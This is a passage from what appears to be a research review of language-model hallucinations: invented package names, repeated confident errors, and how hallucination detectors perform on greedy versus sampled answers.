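The statistical test had only 20 data points, one for each model at each temperature, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. It is also surprising that Qwen's rate stayed near 21% even at T = 5, since Renze and Guven found GPT-3.5's text incoherent at about T = 1.6. A filter such as top-k may have kept the draws close to the top-ranked tokens, in which case the temperature setting changed much less than it seems to.

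The errors differ from those in the Python study. About 45% of the unmatched names are real parts of Rust's standard library that the code appears to treat as separate crates. The most common is "thread", a standard module for running tasks in parallel. A model that has learned the structure of Rust's library incorrectly could make this error at any temperature.

Some of these cases may not be errors. A correct Rust program can import the standard module once and then use the short name "thread", so the count depends on whether the detection program accounts for earlier imports. The study is therefore weak evidence about invented names in the usual sense. It also never runs the same prompt repeatedly, so a stable error rate across temperatures could come from the same errors each time or from different ones.

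### The same inventions in newer models

Newer models still invent package names. In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the prompts from the 2024 study to five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. According to the paper's November 2026 version, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, about the same rate as for the best commercial models in the 2024 study. DeepSeek V3.2, the open model, did about as well as the others, whereas the open models in the 2024 study averaged 21.7%.

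Earlier versions reported higher figures, between 4.6% and 6.1%, which the November version corrects. They compared the names with outdated package lists that lacked recent packages. They also counted some correct code as wrong, because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in code. For example, code that imports "cv2" needs the package "opencv-python".

All five models invented the same 104 names. These are under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names, but they account for about 42% of all the invented mentions. Some invented names therefore recur across prompts and across companies' models. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so he did not test whether a name returns when the same prompt is run again, or whether temperature matters.

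The original study found less sharing, with 81% of the different names its 16 models invented coming from only one model each. The two results are compatible, because a count of different names gives a rare invention the same weight as a common one. Most invented names may be unique to one model while a few shared names make up much of the invented names users see.

Few attackers seem to have taken advantage so far. Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 names had been registered within about six months, at least one with malicious code. Once a package exists under an invented name, checking the registry no longer flags the name.

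### Misconceptions in the training text

Tan and colleagues leave the causes of repeated errors open. They suggest two: common misconceptions in the training text, and biases from later training.

A model that learns to predict human writing also learns to predict the mistakes in it. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely given the model's training text. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief or superstition. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a human participant.

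Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave the true but unhelpful answer "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. One would expect this if larger models learn popular beliefs more accurately, along with everything else.

Another possible explanation was that the questions might have exploited some quirk of phrasing that confuses large models, because Lin and colleagues had developed them by trying them on the largest GPT-3 model. To test this, they changed one to three words in each of a set of questions, which kept the form but removed the misconception. Larger models did better on these. Rewording the original questions hardly changed the scores. Both results suggest that the questions were difficult because of their content.

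This is good evidence that models of that period reproduced popular misconceptions, though Lin and colleagues inferred the source from the models' answers and did not trace each falsehood to particular training texts. It is less direct evidence of repeated errors, because the main results come from greedy decoding, which shows that a falsehood ranks first but not that it would appear in all 15 samples. The researchers did use random samples to select 437 of the questions, but they dropped only questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so a question could stay in the set even if some of its samples were right.

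Later results suggest that shared misconceptions explain only some repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made repeated errors. If shared misconceptions explained most of these errors, models trained on similar web text should repeat the same ones. The comparison is limited because the Llama model is five times larger and may answer more of the questions correctly.

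Invented package names also include both shared and individual errors. In the Rust study, pairs of models shared on average about 44% of their combined set of misused standard modules, but only 16% of their other unmatched names. Confusion about how the language works may come from a common source, while most of the other names appear in only one model's output.

Churilov suggests two sources for the 104 shared names. Tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name, and models may apply a naming convention where it doesn't belong. Just over half of the shared names are one character away from a registered package's name, which fits either source. No direct evidence from the training data supports either suggestion.

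Spracklen and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the invented package names. Packages that had disappeared from PyPI accounted for only 133 of 76,489 invented Python names, or 0.17%. Confusion between languages explained more, since 8.7% of the names belonged to real JavaScript packages. Most names were not slight misspellings either, and nearly half differed from every real name by at least six characters.

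A model can invent a package name while writing code and often reject it when asked directly. When the researchers asked four models whether names from their own output were valid Python packages, three answered correctly more than 75% of the time. The test did not separate invented names that recur across samples from those that appear by chance.

### Prompts that change a known answer

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer to a question it usually gets right. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) and the later *HACK* study looked for such cases. They counted an answer as known if the model got it right in all six attempts, one greedy and five sampled at T = 0.5. They then asked the question again with a different opening text, using greedy decoding.

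One opening is a child's request for help with a school project. Another, with deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students, Alice and Bob. Bob is the weaker of the two and only needs to pass the test. The later study added other characters, realistic requests from users, and instructions to be accurate.

The models wrongly answered between 3.7% and 13.9% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, depending on the model, the questions and the type of opening. Even an instruction to be truthful could cause such errors. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after a request for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

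These experiments show that changing the prompt can replace a right answer with a wrong one, but not which feature of the prompt is responsible. The first test gave the model three sample questions with answers and the second gave only one, so some of the right answers may have been lost because the model had fewer examples.

Simhi and colleagues then measured how certain the models were of their new, wrong answers, using the probability of the first token, its lead over the second-ranked token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from an equal number of wrong ones. In the later study, between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers were on the certain side of the threshold.

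Those percentages apply only to errors on questions the model had answered correctly six times, so they don't measure how common confident errors are on questions the model never gets right. Combining them with the losses above gives a rough range of about 0.3% to 6% for the share of known answers that become confidently wrong.

An answer can also count as highly certain without repeating in every sample. A first token with a probability of 0.5 can pass the threshold, but a model would rarely draw it 15 times in a row. Semantic entropy is the closest measure of repetition because it uses repeated samples. With ten samples at T = 1, 11% of these errors by the base version of Mistral 7B counted as certain on TriviaQA, and 20% did on Natural Questions. In the earlier study, more of Mistral's errors counted as certain when the samples came from T = 0.5, as expected from the table for questions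 A and B.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* prints six examples of confident mistakes, but at least two of the answers are defensible. One question asks for the measure of the number of different species in an area. The reference answer is "biodiversity", but Gemma's answer, "species richness", is the standard term for that measure. Another asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, but the model answered Molly Parker, who played the role in the 2018 remake.

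The researchers in the later study inspected 40 answers marked wrong and found only one that the exact-match rule had judged too strictly. But an answer can differ completely from the reference and still be right, as the answer "Molly Parker" does. Questions with two valid answers may therefore inflate the figures of 9% to 43%, by an amount that is hard to estimate.

### Training after pretraining

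Instruction and chat training tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it can also raise a model's confidence much more than its accuracy.

The same shift appears in the errors that Simhi and colleagues studied. About 20% of these errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B and at least 0.9 in the chat version.

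Chat training can raise a wrong answer's probability enough that it is likely to repeat in every sample. Suppose a base model gives a one-token wrong answer a probability of 50% at T = 1 and divides the rest equally among five other answers. At T = 0.5, the wrong answer has a probability of 83%, and the chance that 15 samples all repeat it is about 6%. Now suppose that after chat training, the wrong answer has a probability of 90% at T = 1 and a single rival has 10%. At T = 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 98.8%, and the chance that 15 samples all repeat it is 83%.

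The higher probabilities have been measured, but their effect on the number of repeated errors is still conjecture. All nine models in the study by Tan and colleagues had already received chat training, so there is no count of repeated errors before and after it. The share of errors that pass the certainty threshold also doesn't always rise. Measured by first-token probability, Mistral's share rose from 18% to 22% on TriviaQA but fell from 40% to 29% on Natural Questions. The threshold differs for each model, and training also raises the probability of right answers, so an error needs a higher probability to pass it.

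### Whether confident errors are only noise

A sceptic could object that confident errors need no special explanation. Confidence and accuracy are not perfectly related, so any large set of wrong answers will include some with high probabilities.

Random sampling alone cannot explain many repeated errors. If a wrong answer had a probability of 50%, the chance of getting it in all 15 samples would be 0.003%. Chance is a more plausible explanation if it affects the model's probabilities, which might be high for a wrong answer on one question and low on another for no lasting reason. A small change in the prompt would then produce a different set of confident errors.

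Simhi and colleagues tested this by measuring the overlap between the confident errors under the child's prompt and those under the Alice and Bob prompt. They calculated overlap as the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For comparison, they drew random groups of the same size from all the errors under each prompt, 10,000 times. They also measured the overlap between the least confident errors. The table gives the results for TriviaQA, with first-token probability as the measure of confidence.

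| Model | Random errors | Least confident | Most confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 18% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 19% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 7% | 10% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B, chat version | 8% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 8% | 19% | 36% |

In every row, the most confident errors overlap far more than random ones. *HACK* repeated the comparison with seven groups of realistic prompts and again found more overlap than expected by chance. High confidence in a wrong answer is therefore partly a stable property of the model and the question.

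The least confident errors also overlap more than random ones, and in the three base models they overlap almost as much as the most confident errors do. This would happen if each question had its own typical level of confidence that changed little between the two prompts, so the test does not show that confident errors are a separate kind with their own cause. The larger difference in the chat versions of Mistral and Gemma is better evidence that confident errors are unusually persistent.

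Questions with faulty reference answers could also pass this test. A model that confidently names Molly Parker under one prompt is likely to name her under another, and the comparison would count both answers as the same stable error even if the reference answer were wrong.

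## What a warning about the greedy answer says about a sampled one

Researchers often test detectors on greedy answers only. Greedy answers are easy to reproduce, and each question then needs just one label. *Grad Detect* (2026), which introduces a new detector, generated all its responses at T = 0 for this reason. Vashurin and colleagues chose not to score random samples after measuring how much accuracy sampling cost. But many systems send their users sampled answers, so applying such a detector to them involves an inference:

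1. The signal predicts that the greedy answer to a question is wrong.
2. The system sends the user a sampled answer to the same question.
3. Therefore, the signal predicts that the user's answer is wrong.

To conclude from a warning about the greedy answer that the sampled answer is wrong, one must also assume that the sampled answer is wrong whenever the greedy answer is. To take the absence of a warning as reassurance, one must assume that the sampled answer is right whenever the greedy answer is. Both assumptions are reasonable for short answers at a low temperature. In experiments by Simhi and colleagues, one greedy answer and five samples at T = 0.5 were either all right or all wrong on at least 94% of the questions. The assumptions fail more often at higher temperatures and in longer texts.

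### Three ways the inference fails

Suppose the greedy answer about Australia's capital is "Sydney" and the detector flags it. If the sampled answer is "Canberra", the user sees a warning on a true statement, which is a false alarm.

Now suppose another model ranks Canberra first. The detector correctly gives no warning about that answer, but the system happens to sample "Sydney". The user reads a false statement without a warning, so the detector has missed an error.

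The greedy and sampled answers can also be wrong in different ways. If the greedy answer is "Sydney" and the user reads "Melbourne", the warning is correct, but the detector never checked the claim about Melbourne. This hardly matters if the warning only marks the answer as suspect. But if it includes a reason or a correction, such as "Sydney is not the capital", that part doesn't address the answer the user read. The mismatch can be greater in a long text, because a sampled biography may contain none of the names and dates that the detector flagged in the greedy version.

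### What a perfect detector would miss

The earlier test of 12 A, 8 B and 80 C questions shows how much these failures matter. Greedy decoding gets all the A and B questions wrong and all the C questions right. Suppose a perfect detector of greedy errors flags exactly those 20 wrong answers, and the system then samples one answer per question at T = 1. The sampled answers are wrong 70% of the time on A, 99% on B and 10% on C, so the expected number of errors is 8.4 + 7.9 + 8.0 = 24.3.

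| Result at T = 1 | Expected number of answers |
|---|---|
| Warning, same error as the greedy answer | 15.0 |
| Warning, different error | 1.3 |
| Warning, but the answer is right | 3.7 |
| No warning, but the answer is wrong | 8.0 |
| No warning, and the answer is right | 72.0 |

The detector catches 16.3 of the 24.3 errors, or 67%, and 82% of its 20 alarms are correct. All eight missed errors are on C questions, which the greedy path gets right. The results at other temperatures are:

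| T | Wrong answers | Errors caught | Alarms that are correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 17.9 | 98.5% | 88% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 24.3 | 67% | 82% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 30% | 83% | 0.61 |

At T = 0.5, the detector misses only about 1.5% of the errors. As the temperature rises further, most alarms remain correct, because the model does badly on A and B questions at every temperature, but the absence of an alarm becomes much weaker evidence that an answer is correct. At T = 2, about half the answers to C questions are wrong, and the detector flags none of them.

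A better score for each question would hardly help. At T = 1, the best possible score would rank questions by how often their samples are wrong (B, then A, then C) and would have an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.81 for the perfect detector of greedy errors. A score that is the same for all samples of a question cannot distinguish right answers to that question from wrong ones, so a detector can do better only by using the sampled answer itself.

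The mix of questions is invented, but published error rates also limit what such a detector could catch. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) compared greedy answers with ten samples per question at T = 1 and a top-p of 0.95. On TriviaQA, 42.7% of Llama 7B's greedy answers and 76.9% of its samples were wrong. A perfect detector of greedy errors would flag 42.7% of the questions. Even if every sample on those questions were wrong, it would catch only 42.7 / 76.9, or 56%, of the sampled errors.

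| Model | Greedy answers wrong | Samples wrong | Maximum share of sampled errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 42.7% | 76.9% | 56% |
| Alpaca 7B | 65.8% | 73.4% | 90% |
| Vicuna 7B | 85.4% | 93.8% | 91% |
| Gemma 2B | 56.2% | 82.8% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 25.7% | 52.8% | 49% |

The high limits for Alpaca and Vicuna mainly reflect how often those models are wrong under greedy decoding. Some of the sampled errors may not be false statements, because the grading relied on word overlap with a reference answer and counted refusals as wrong. The models are also small and somewhat old. Still, for two of the five models, at least 44% of the sampled errors were on questions the model answered correctly under greedy decoding.

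### Probes that run before the answer begins

A probe can read a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. Those activations are the same whether the model then decodes greedily or samples. What the probe learns to predict therefore depends on the labels in its training data.

A probe trained on labels from greedy answers learns to estimate the chance that the greedy answer is wrong, while one trained on labels from one random sample per question learns to estimate the average error rate of samples at the sampling temperature. This is because the usual training objectives, squared error and log loss, are minimized by predicting the average label among questions the probe can't tell apart. The ideal prediction on A questions is 100% for greedy answers and 70% for samples at T = 1. On C questions, it is 0% for greedy answers and 10% for samples.

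A probe trained on greedy labels may still rank questions usefully for sampled answers, since questions that are hard for greedy decoding tend to be hard for sampling too. But its predicted probabilities will be inaccurate. For example, a prediction of almost no risk on a C question would be badly wrong for a user who receives a sample at T = 1.

These early probes can be weak even on greedy answers. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested seven models on 500 TriviaQA questions, using greedy answers as labels. They compared the probe with a confidence score based on the token probabilities of the finished answer. The AUROCs for the four largest models were:

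| Model | Probe before the first token | Confidence in the finished answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.663 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.658 | 0.730 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.603 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.630 | 0.752 |

The probe's advantage is that it warns early enough for a system to look up the facts or decline to answer before the user sees a false statement. Roy and colleagues also tried to correct errors by shifting the activations along the direction the probe had found. They tried six strengths on each of seven models, and none of these 42 combinations turned a wrong answer into a right one. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or the intervention may have been too crude.

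Roy and colleagues repeated their experiments with sampling at T = 0.7 and with a top-p of 0.9. They report the same pattern in how detection changes across token positions, but give no AUROCs for these runs. The repeat suggests that the pattern is not specific to greedy decoding, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a probe loses when the labels change from greedy to sampled answers.

Early probes seem to do better on code. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether a program would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. The label for each task came from the model's first attempt, so when attempts can differ, it doesn't measure how often the model succeeds.

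Using several samples doesn't remove the problem if one right answer is enough for the label to count a success. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) draws three answers at T = 0.8 and counts a question as an error only if all three are wrong. If 70% of a model's samples on a question are wrong, all three will be wrong only 34% of the time, so the question will usually count as a success even though a user who gets one answer will usually get a wrong one. This label measures whether the model can find the right answer in three tries, which is closer to pass@k than to the reliability of a single answer.

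### The probability of the greedy text

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, propose the improbability of the greedy text as a detection signal. Their measure, G-NLL (greedy negative log-likelihood), is

G-NLL = −Σ_t ln max p(token t | question, earlier tokens)

The formula takes the probability of the top-ranked token at each step. The result, which is not adjusted for length, is the greedy answer's negative log-probability, so a higher value is more suspicious.

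Aichberger and colleagues derive the measure from the zero–one score, which gives credit only for the most likely text, y*. Under this score, the model's uncertainty about its own output is 1 − P(y*). Finding y* would require searching an enormous number of texts, so they approximate it with the greedy text.

G-NLL also shows how likely a sampled answer is to match the greedy one. At T = 1 without a filter, the chance that a sample repeats the greedy text word for word is

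P(same text) = exp(−G-NLL)

At temperature 1 with no sampling filter, the probability of sampling the exact greedy answer is exp(−G-NLL), where G-NLL is the negative log-likelihood of that answer. For a G-NLL of 1.02, this is 36%. When G-NLL is low, the user will probably receive the greedy text, so a verdict on that text applies directly. When G-NLL is high, the user will probably receive different wording, which may or may not make the same claim. At other settings, one must recompute the probabilities with the deployed system's temperature and filter.

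When G-NLL is low, what is true of the greedy answer is probably true of the sampled one, but the answer can still be false. In the 100-question test, G-NLL is 0.51 on the A questions, 0.11 on C and 0.02 on B. The B questions therefore look safest by this measure, although the model almost always gets them wrong.

Aichberger and colleagues tested G-NLL on six open models with trivia, search-engine questions and simple arithmetic problems. Its average AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best alternative, a form of semantic entropy based on ten samples. G-NLL ranked first in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer length and grading method. It also takes much less compute because it needs only one greedy answer.

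All these results measure how well a method predicts whether the greedy answer is correct. This may favor G-NLL, which is computed from that answer, over semantic entropy, which measures how much other answers vary. G-NLL's lead of 0.014 could shrink or reverse if the task were to predict errors in sampled answers.

Aichberger and colleagues also replaced the greedy text's probability with that of a single sampled text. This lowered the AUROC under the same evaluation on TriviaQA, and they conclude that a good estimate of the most likely text matters. The experiment also shows the harm from a mismatch in the opposite direction, because it used a sampled text's probability to score a greedy answer. It doesn't show that a sampled text's probability poorly predicts errors in that same text.

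The results of Suresh and colleagues suggest that a sampled answer's own token probabilities can be a good guide to whether it is wrong. One of their baselines was an uncertainty score based on these probabilities. Averaged over their question sets, its AUROC was higher on sampled answers than on greedy ones for all five models. For Llama 7B, it was 0.84 on sampled answers and 0.69 on greedy ones. A likely reason is that an unlucky draw leaves an improbable token in the text, whereas a greedy error consists entirely of top-ranked tokens.

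### How widely the samples spread

Semantic entropy comes from the sampled answers and has no direct connection to the greedy one, although researchers commonly test it on greedy answers. For questions with one right answer, the spread of the samples gives a firm lower limit on their error rate. If p_max is the share of the samples in the largest group, then

share of wrong samples ≥ 1 − p_max

At most one group can be right, and no group is larger than p_max. In the earlier example, the most common answer makes up five of the ten samples, so at least five samples are wrong, whichever city is the capital. The spread sets no such limit for the greedy answer, which could be right even if most samples disagree with it. When the samples disagree widely, a warning is therefore better justified for a sampled answer than for the greedy one.

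The limit works in one direction only, since samples that all agree may still all be wrong. It also depends on grouping the samples correctly by meaning, and it applies to samples drawn at the detector's temperature. If the system generates its answers at T = 1 and the detector samples at T = 0.5, the detector will usually underestimate the disagreement among the system's answers.

Sampling at a temperature other than the deployed one does not clearly improve detection accuracy. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested detectors with samples drawn at five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. At higher temperatures, there were generally fewer questions on which all the samples had the same meaning, but AUROC did not consistently improve. Extra variety can expose an alternative answer, or it can add differences unrelated to error.

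The limit fails for questions that have more than one right answer. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) gives the example "What is a date?", where "date" could mean a fruit, a calendar day or a romantic meeting. A model that gives all three answers has high semantic entropy without making a mistake. The greedy and sampled answers can then differ and both be right.

Ilia and Aziz therefore propose to judge each sample separately and count how many are acceptable. For N samples y_1, …, y_N, their measure is

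PROBAR = (number of acceptable samples) / N

PROBAR stands for the probability of adequate responses. A separate language model judges whether each sample is acceptable, without seeing the reference answers. PROBAR thus estimates the chance that a single sample will be acceptable, which is what matters to a user who receives only one. Yet in their main question-answering tests, Ilia and Aziz graded PROBAR on how well it predicted whether the greedy answer was correct.

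They also made one of the few direct comparisons of greedy and sampled targets, using 50 ambiguous questions about short passages, four models from Meta's OPT family and human labels for every answer. They computed the AUROC of several signals with the greedy answer as the target, then did the same with a randomly chosen sample as the target, averaging over five random choices. The two sets of results followed a similar trend.

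This evidence is encouraging but limited. With only 50 questions, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06 or more, so the comparison could miss a sizable difference. The target answers also came from the same ten samples that Ilia and Aziz used to compute the signals, so one tenth of each PROBAR score came from the answer it was supposed to predict. This gives PROBAR a small unfair advantage. Finally, a similar trend means only that the signals compare with one another in much the same way, not that a warning about a particular greedy answer is usually correct for the sample.

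### Probes trained on greedy answers and tested on samples

If a probe reads the finished greedy answer, its verdict has all the problems described above. It could read the finished sampled answer instead, but a probe trained on greedy answers may not work on sampled ones.

Few published experiments test this, but one by Suresh and colleagues does so unusually directly. Their detector, CLAP (cross-layer attention probing), uses the activations from all of a model's layers at the end of the answer. They trained one version on greedy answers only and another on greedy answers plus eight or ten samples per question, drawn at T = 1 with a top-p of 0.95. The table gives the AUROCs on TriviaQA.

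| Model | Trained on greedy, tested on greedy | Trained on greedy, tested on samples | Trained on both, tested on samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.912 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.873 | 0.874 | 0.903 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.933 | 0.921 | 0.952 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.780 | 0.810 | 0.888 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 0.863 | 0.886 | 0.918 |

The probe trained on greedy answers did about as well on samples as on greedy answers, and sometimes better. But the sampled errors were easier to detect, so this doesn't rule out a loss from switching to samples. The probe beat the simple token-probability baseline for all five models on greedy answers, but fell slightly behind it for three of them on samples. After training on both kinds of answer, the probe beat the baseline for all five again.

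Training on samples raised the AUROC on samples by 0.03 to 0.08. The version trained on samples had about eleven times as many training answers, so the amount of data might explain part of the gain. But if quantity were the main reason, detection on greedy answers should have improved too, and the AUROC on those answers changed by less than 0.01 for every model, averaged over all the question sets.

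The largest gain came on the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA. For Llama 7B, the probe trained on greedy answers had an AUROC of 0.516 on samples, hardly better than guessing, while the probe trained on both greedy and sampled answers reached 0.864. However, 67% of Llama 7B's samples on these questions counted as wrong, more than random guessing would produce, probably because many never reached a clear yes or no. The second probe may therefore have learned partly to recognize broken text, which is useful but different from detecting false claims.

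All these tests ran the probe on the sampled answer. They show that a detector can often transfer from greedy to sampled text, but not that its result for a greedy answer also applies to a sample it was not run on.

### Whether sampled errors are easier to detect

Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether detectors do better on sampled text. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) trained probes on answers from several temperatures. It used 1,000 wrong and 1,000 right answers at each temperature, so that the higher error rate at high temperatures would not distort the comparison. Detection improved for every model as the temperature rose.

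*Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), which introduces a method for removing uninformative steps from a model's reasoning before checking it, found the opposite. All the detectors did better on greedy reasoning than on reasoning sampled at T = 0.5. The difference was especially large for perplexity and the model's stated confidence.

The length of the text may explain the disagreement. In a short answer, an improbable token is often the wrong name, which makes the error easy to spot. In a long chain of reasoning, sampling produces many odd but harmless word choices that can hide the few tokens that matter. No experiment has separated this explanation from other differences between the studies. Either way, an AUROC measured on greedy answers can be higher or lower than the AUROC for the sampled answers that users receive.

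### Probes that read the text as it appears

A probe can also check each token as the model produces it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find made-up names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers. The probe gives each token a score between 0 and 1, and a name or date gets the highest score of any token in it. Because the probe scores the text that the user receives, its warnings apply to those exact words.

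For Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. A stronger probe, which also makes small trained adjustments to the model's weights, reached 0.90. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of correct details, it found 72% of the made-up ones.

Obeso and colleagues generated the long answers almost greedily, at T = 0.1, where a token half as probable as the top one is about 1,000 times less likely to be drawn. Their results therefore don't show how well the probes would work at T = 1.

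For their trivia test, they drew five answers to each question at T = 1 and kept the question only if all five were right or all five were wrong. This rule would discard 83% of questions like A, on which greedy and sampled answers often differ, but only about 5% of questions like B. The stronger probe's AUROC of 0.98 on this test is therefore weak evidence of how it performs on questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. The labels for a third test, on mathematics, came from greedy answers.

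Another experiment gives some reason to expect the probes to work at higher temperatures. A probe attached to one model could detect made-up details in another model's text, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on its own model's text. Like sampled text, another model's text contains many words that the first model would not have ranked first. But the other models also wrote at T = 0.1, so their texts contained few of the accidental errors that a high temperature produces.

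### Scoring the answer or predicting the error rate

A developer with access to a model's activations can run the detector on the text that the system sends, instead of drawing an inference from a warning about the greedy answer. The results of Suresh and colleagues suggest training that detector on answers sampled at the deployed temperature, and also on greedy answers if the system sometimes sends them.

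The detector can also choose between answers. Suresh and colleagues tested a system that checks the greedy answer and, if the probe flags it, replaces it with one generated by DoLa, a decoding method that compares the predictions of a model's later and earlier layers. Averaged over three models and two question sets, this raised the share of right answers from 42.1% to 53.8%. Using DoLa for every question gave 49.1%.

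In another version, the system also checks the second answer and declines to respond if the probe flags both. It declined 27% of the questions, compared with 51.5% for a system that gave up after the first flag. Similar shares of the answers they sent were right, 65.7% and 67.6% respectively. Per 100 questions, the second attempt raised the number of right answers from about 33 to 48 and the number of wrong ones from about 15 to 25. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a false statement is compared with no answer.

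If the greedy answer is available, comparing it with the sampled one also helps. In the 100-question test at T = 1, the perfect detector could first judge the greedy answer. The system would then warn the user if the greedy answer is wrong and the sample agrees with it, or if the greedy answer is right and the sample disagrees. This rule catches 23.0 of the 24.3 errors, or 95%, with no false alarms. It misses only the cases where both answers are wrong but differ. The rule assumes one right answer per question, so it would fail on "What is a date?", which has more than one. With a detector this good, it would also be simpler to send the greedy answer whenever the detector judges it right.

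A probe that warns before the answer begins has no text to score, so its target should be the error rate at the deployed temperature. A developer can estimate that rate by sampling several answers to each training question with the deployed settings and labeling each one, then train the probe to predict the share that are wrong. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains probes of this kind to predict a model's expected success rate, and separate probes to predict success under different decoding methods.

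Ten labels per question give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the true rate is 70%, the estimate will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. A probe can average out much of this noise over many similar questions, but not systematic mistakes in the labels. The automatic judge Ilia and Aziz chose for their main experiments agreed with human labels on only 76% to 77% of the sampled answers in their 50-question check.

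The labels also become outdated when the settings change. On C questions, the error rate is 0.3% at T = 0.5 and 10% at T = 1, so a probe that accurately predicts the rate at T = 0.5 would understate it about thirtyfold at T = 1.

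## How detectors perform on repeated errors

When a model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 samples at T = 0.5, a user who samples at that temperature will probably get the same falsehood that the detector examined. A warning about the greedy answer would therefore apply to the user's answer too, but many detectors rate repeated errors as safe.

### Why agreement hides an error

Because semantic entropy is at its lowest when all the samples agree, a repeated error looks at least as safe as any right answer. Suppose the detector's samples agree on every repeated error and on a share c of the right answers. Each repeated error then ties with those right answers and looks safer than all the others. A tie counts as half a success, so

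AUROC = c / 2

The AUROC can never exceed 0.5. If the samples agree on 90% of the right answers, it is 0.45, which is worse than guessing, because the detector flags only right answers.

The answer's probability is a poor signal of these errors for a related reason. An answer that appears in every sample usually has a high probability, whether it is right or wrong. To have an even chance of appearing in all 15 samples, an answer needs a probability of 95.5% at T = 0.5. For a model that chooses between two options in one step, this corresponds to 82% at T = 1. Many right answers are no more probable than that. The signal is still somewhat useful because it also depends on wording, and a model may word a falsehood less predictably than a truth.

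An overall AUROC can conceal the weakness. If a share s of the errors are repeated, and the detector compares both kinds of error with the same right answers, then

AUROC (all errors) = s × AUROC (repeated) + (1 − s) × AUROC (varying)

### Matched tests of the two kinds of error

Tan and colleagues measured the two parts separately. For each model and dataset, they built one test set whose wrong answers were all repeated errors and another whose wrong answers all varied between samples. The two sets matched in their number of wrong answers and in their number of right answers, so a probe had the same number of examples to learn from in each.

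The tests covered four chat models on SciQ and TriviaQA, which gives eight pairs of test sets. Semantic entropy used ten samples at T = 0.5. The probe was a small neural network that took the activations at the answer's last token as input. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ and averages over all eight pairs.

| Signal | Llama, repeated | Llama, varying | Average, repeated | Average, varying |
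|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Same-dataset probe plus a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Among the signals that need no training, semantic entropy detects varying errors best and repeated errors worst. Its AUROC on repeated errors ranges from 0.36 to 0.54. It can slightly exceed 0.5 if the detector's ten samples disagree on an error that all 15 earlier samples repeated.

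Given its two scores on Llama, semantic entropy would have an overall AUROC of about 0.78 if a quarter of the errors were repeated, and 0.67 if half were. Repeated errors make up a larger share of mistakes in larger models, so the detector's overall score could fall as models grow even if it performed no worse on either kind of error.

### When two of three samples agree

*The Detectability Gap* finds a similar weakness under a looser definition. It covers two models that write from left to right, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and two diffusion models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, which start with blanks and fill them in over many steps. Each model answered 200 to 1,050 questions from each of three datasets, three times per question.

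When all three answers were wrong, the error counted as "Ghost" if at least two of them matched and "Flickering" if all three differed. Disagreement between the answers had an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 on Ghost errors and 0.80 to 0.96 on Flickering errors. The study acknowledges that this comparison is largely circular, because it uses the same disagreement to classify the errors and to detect them.

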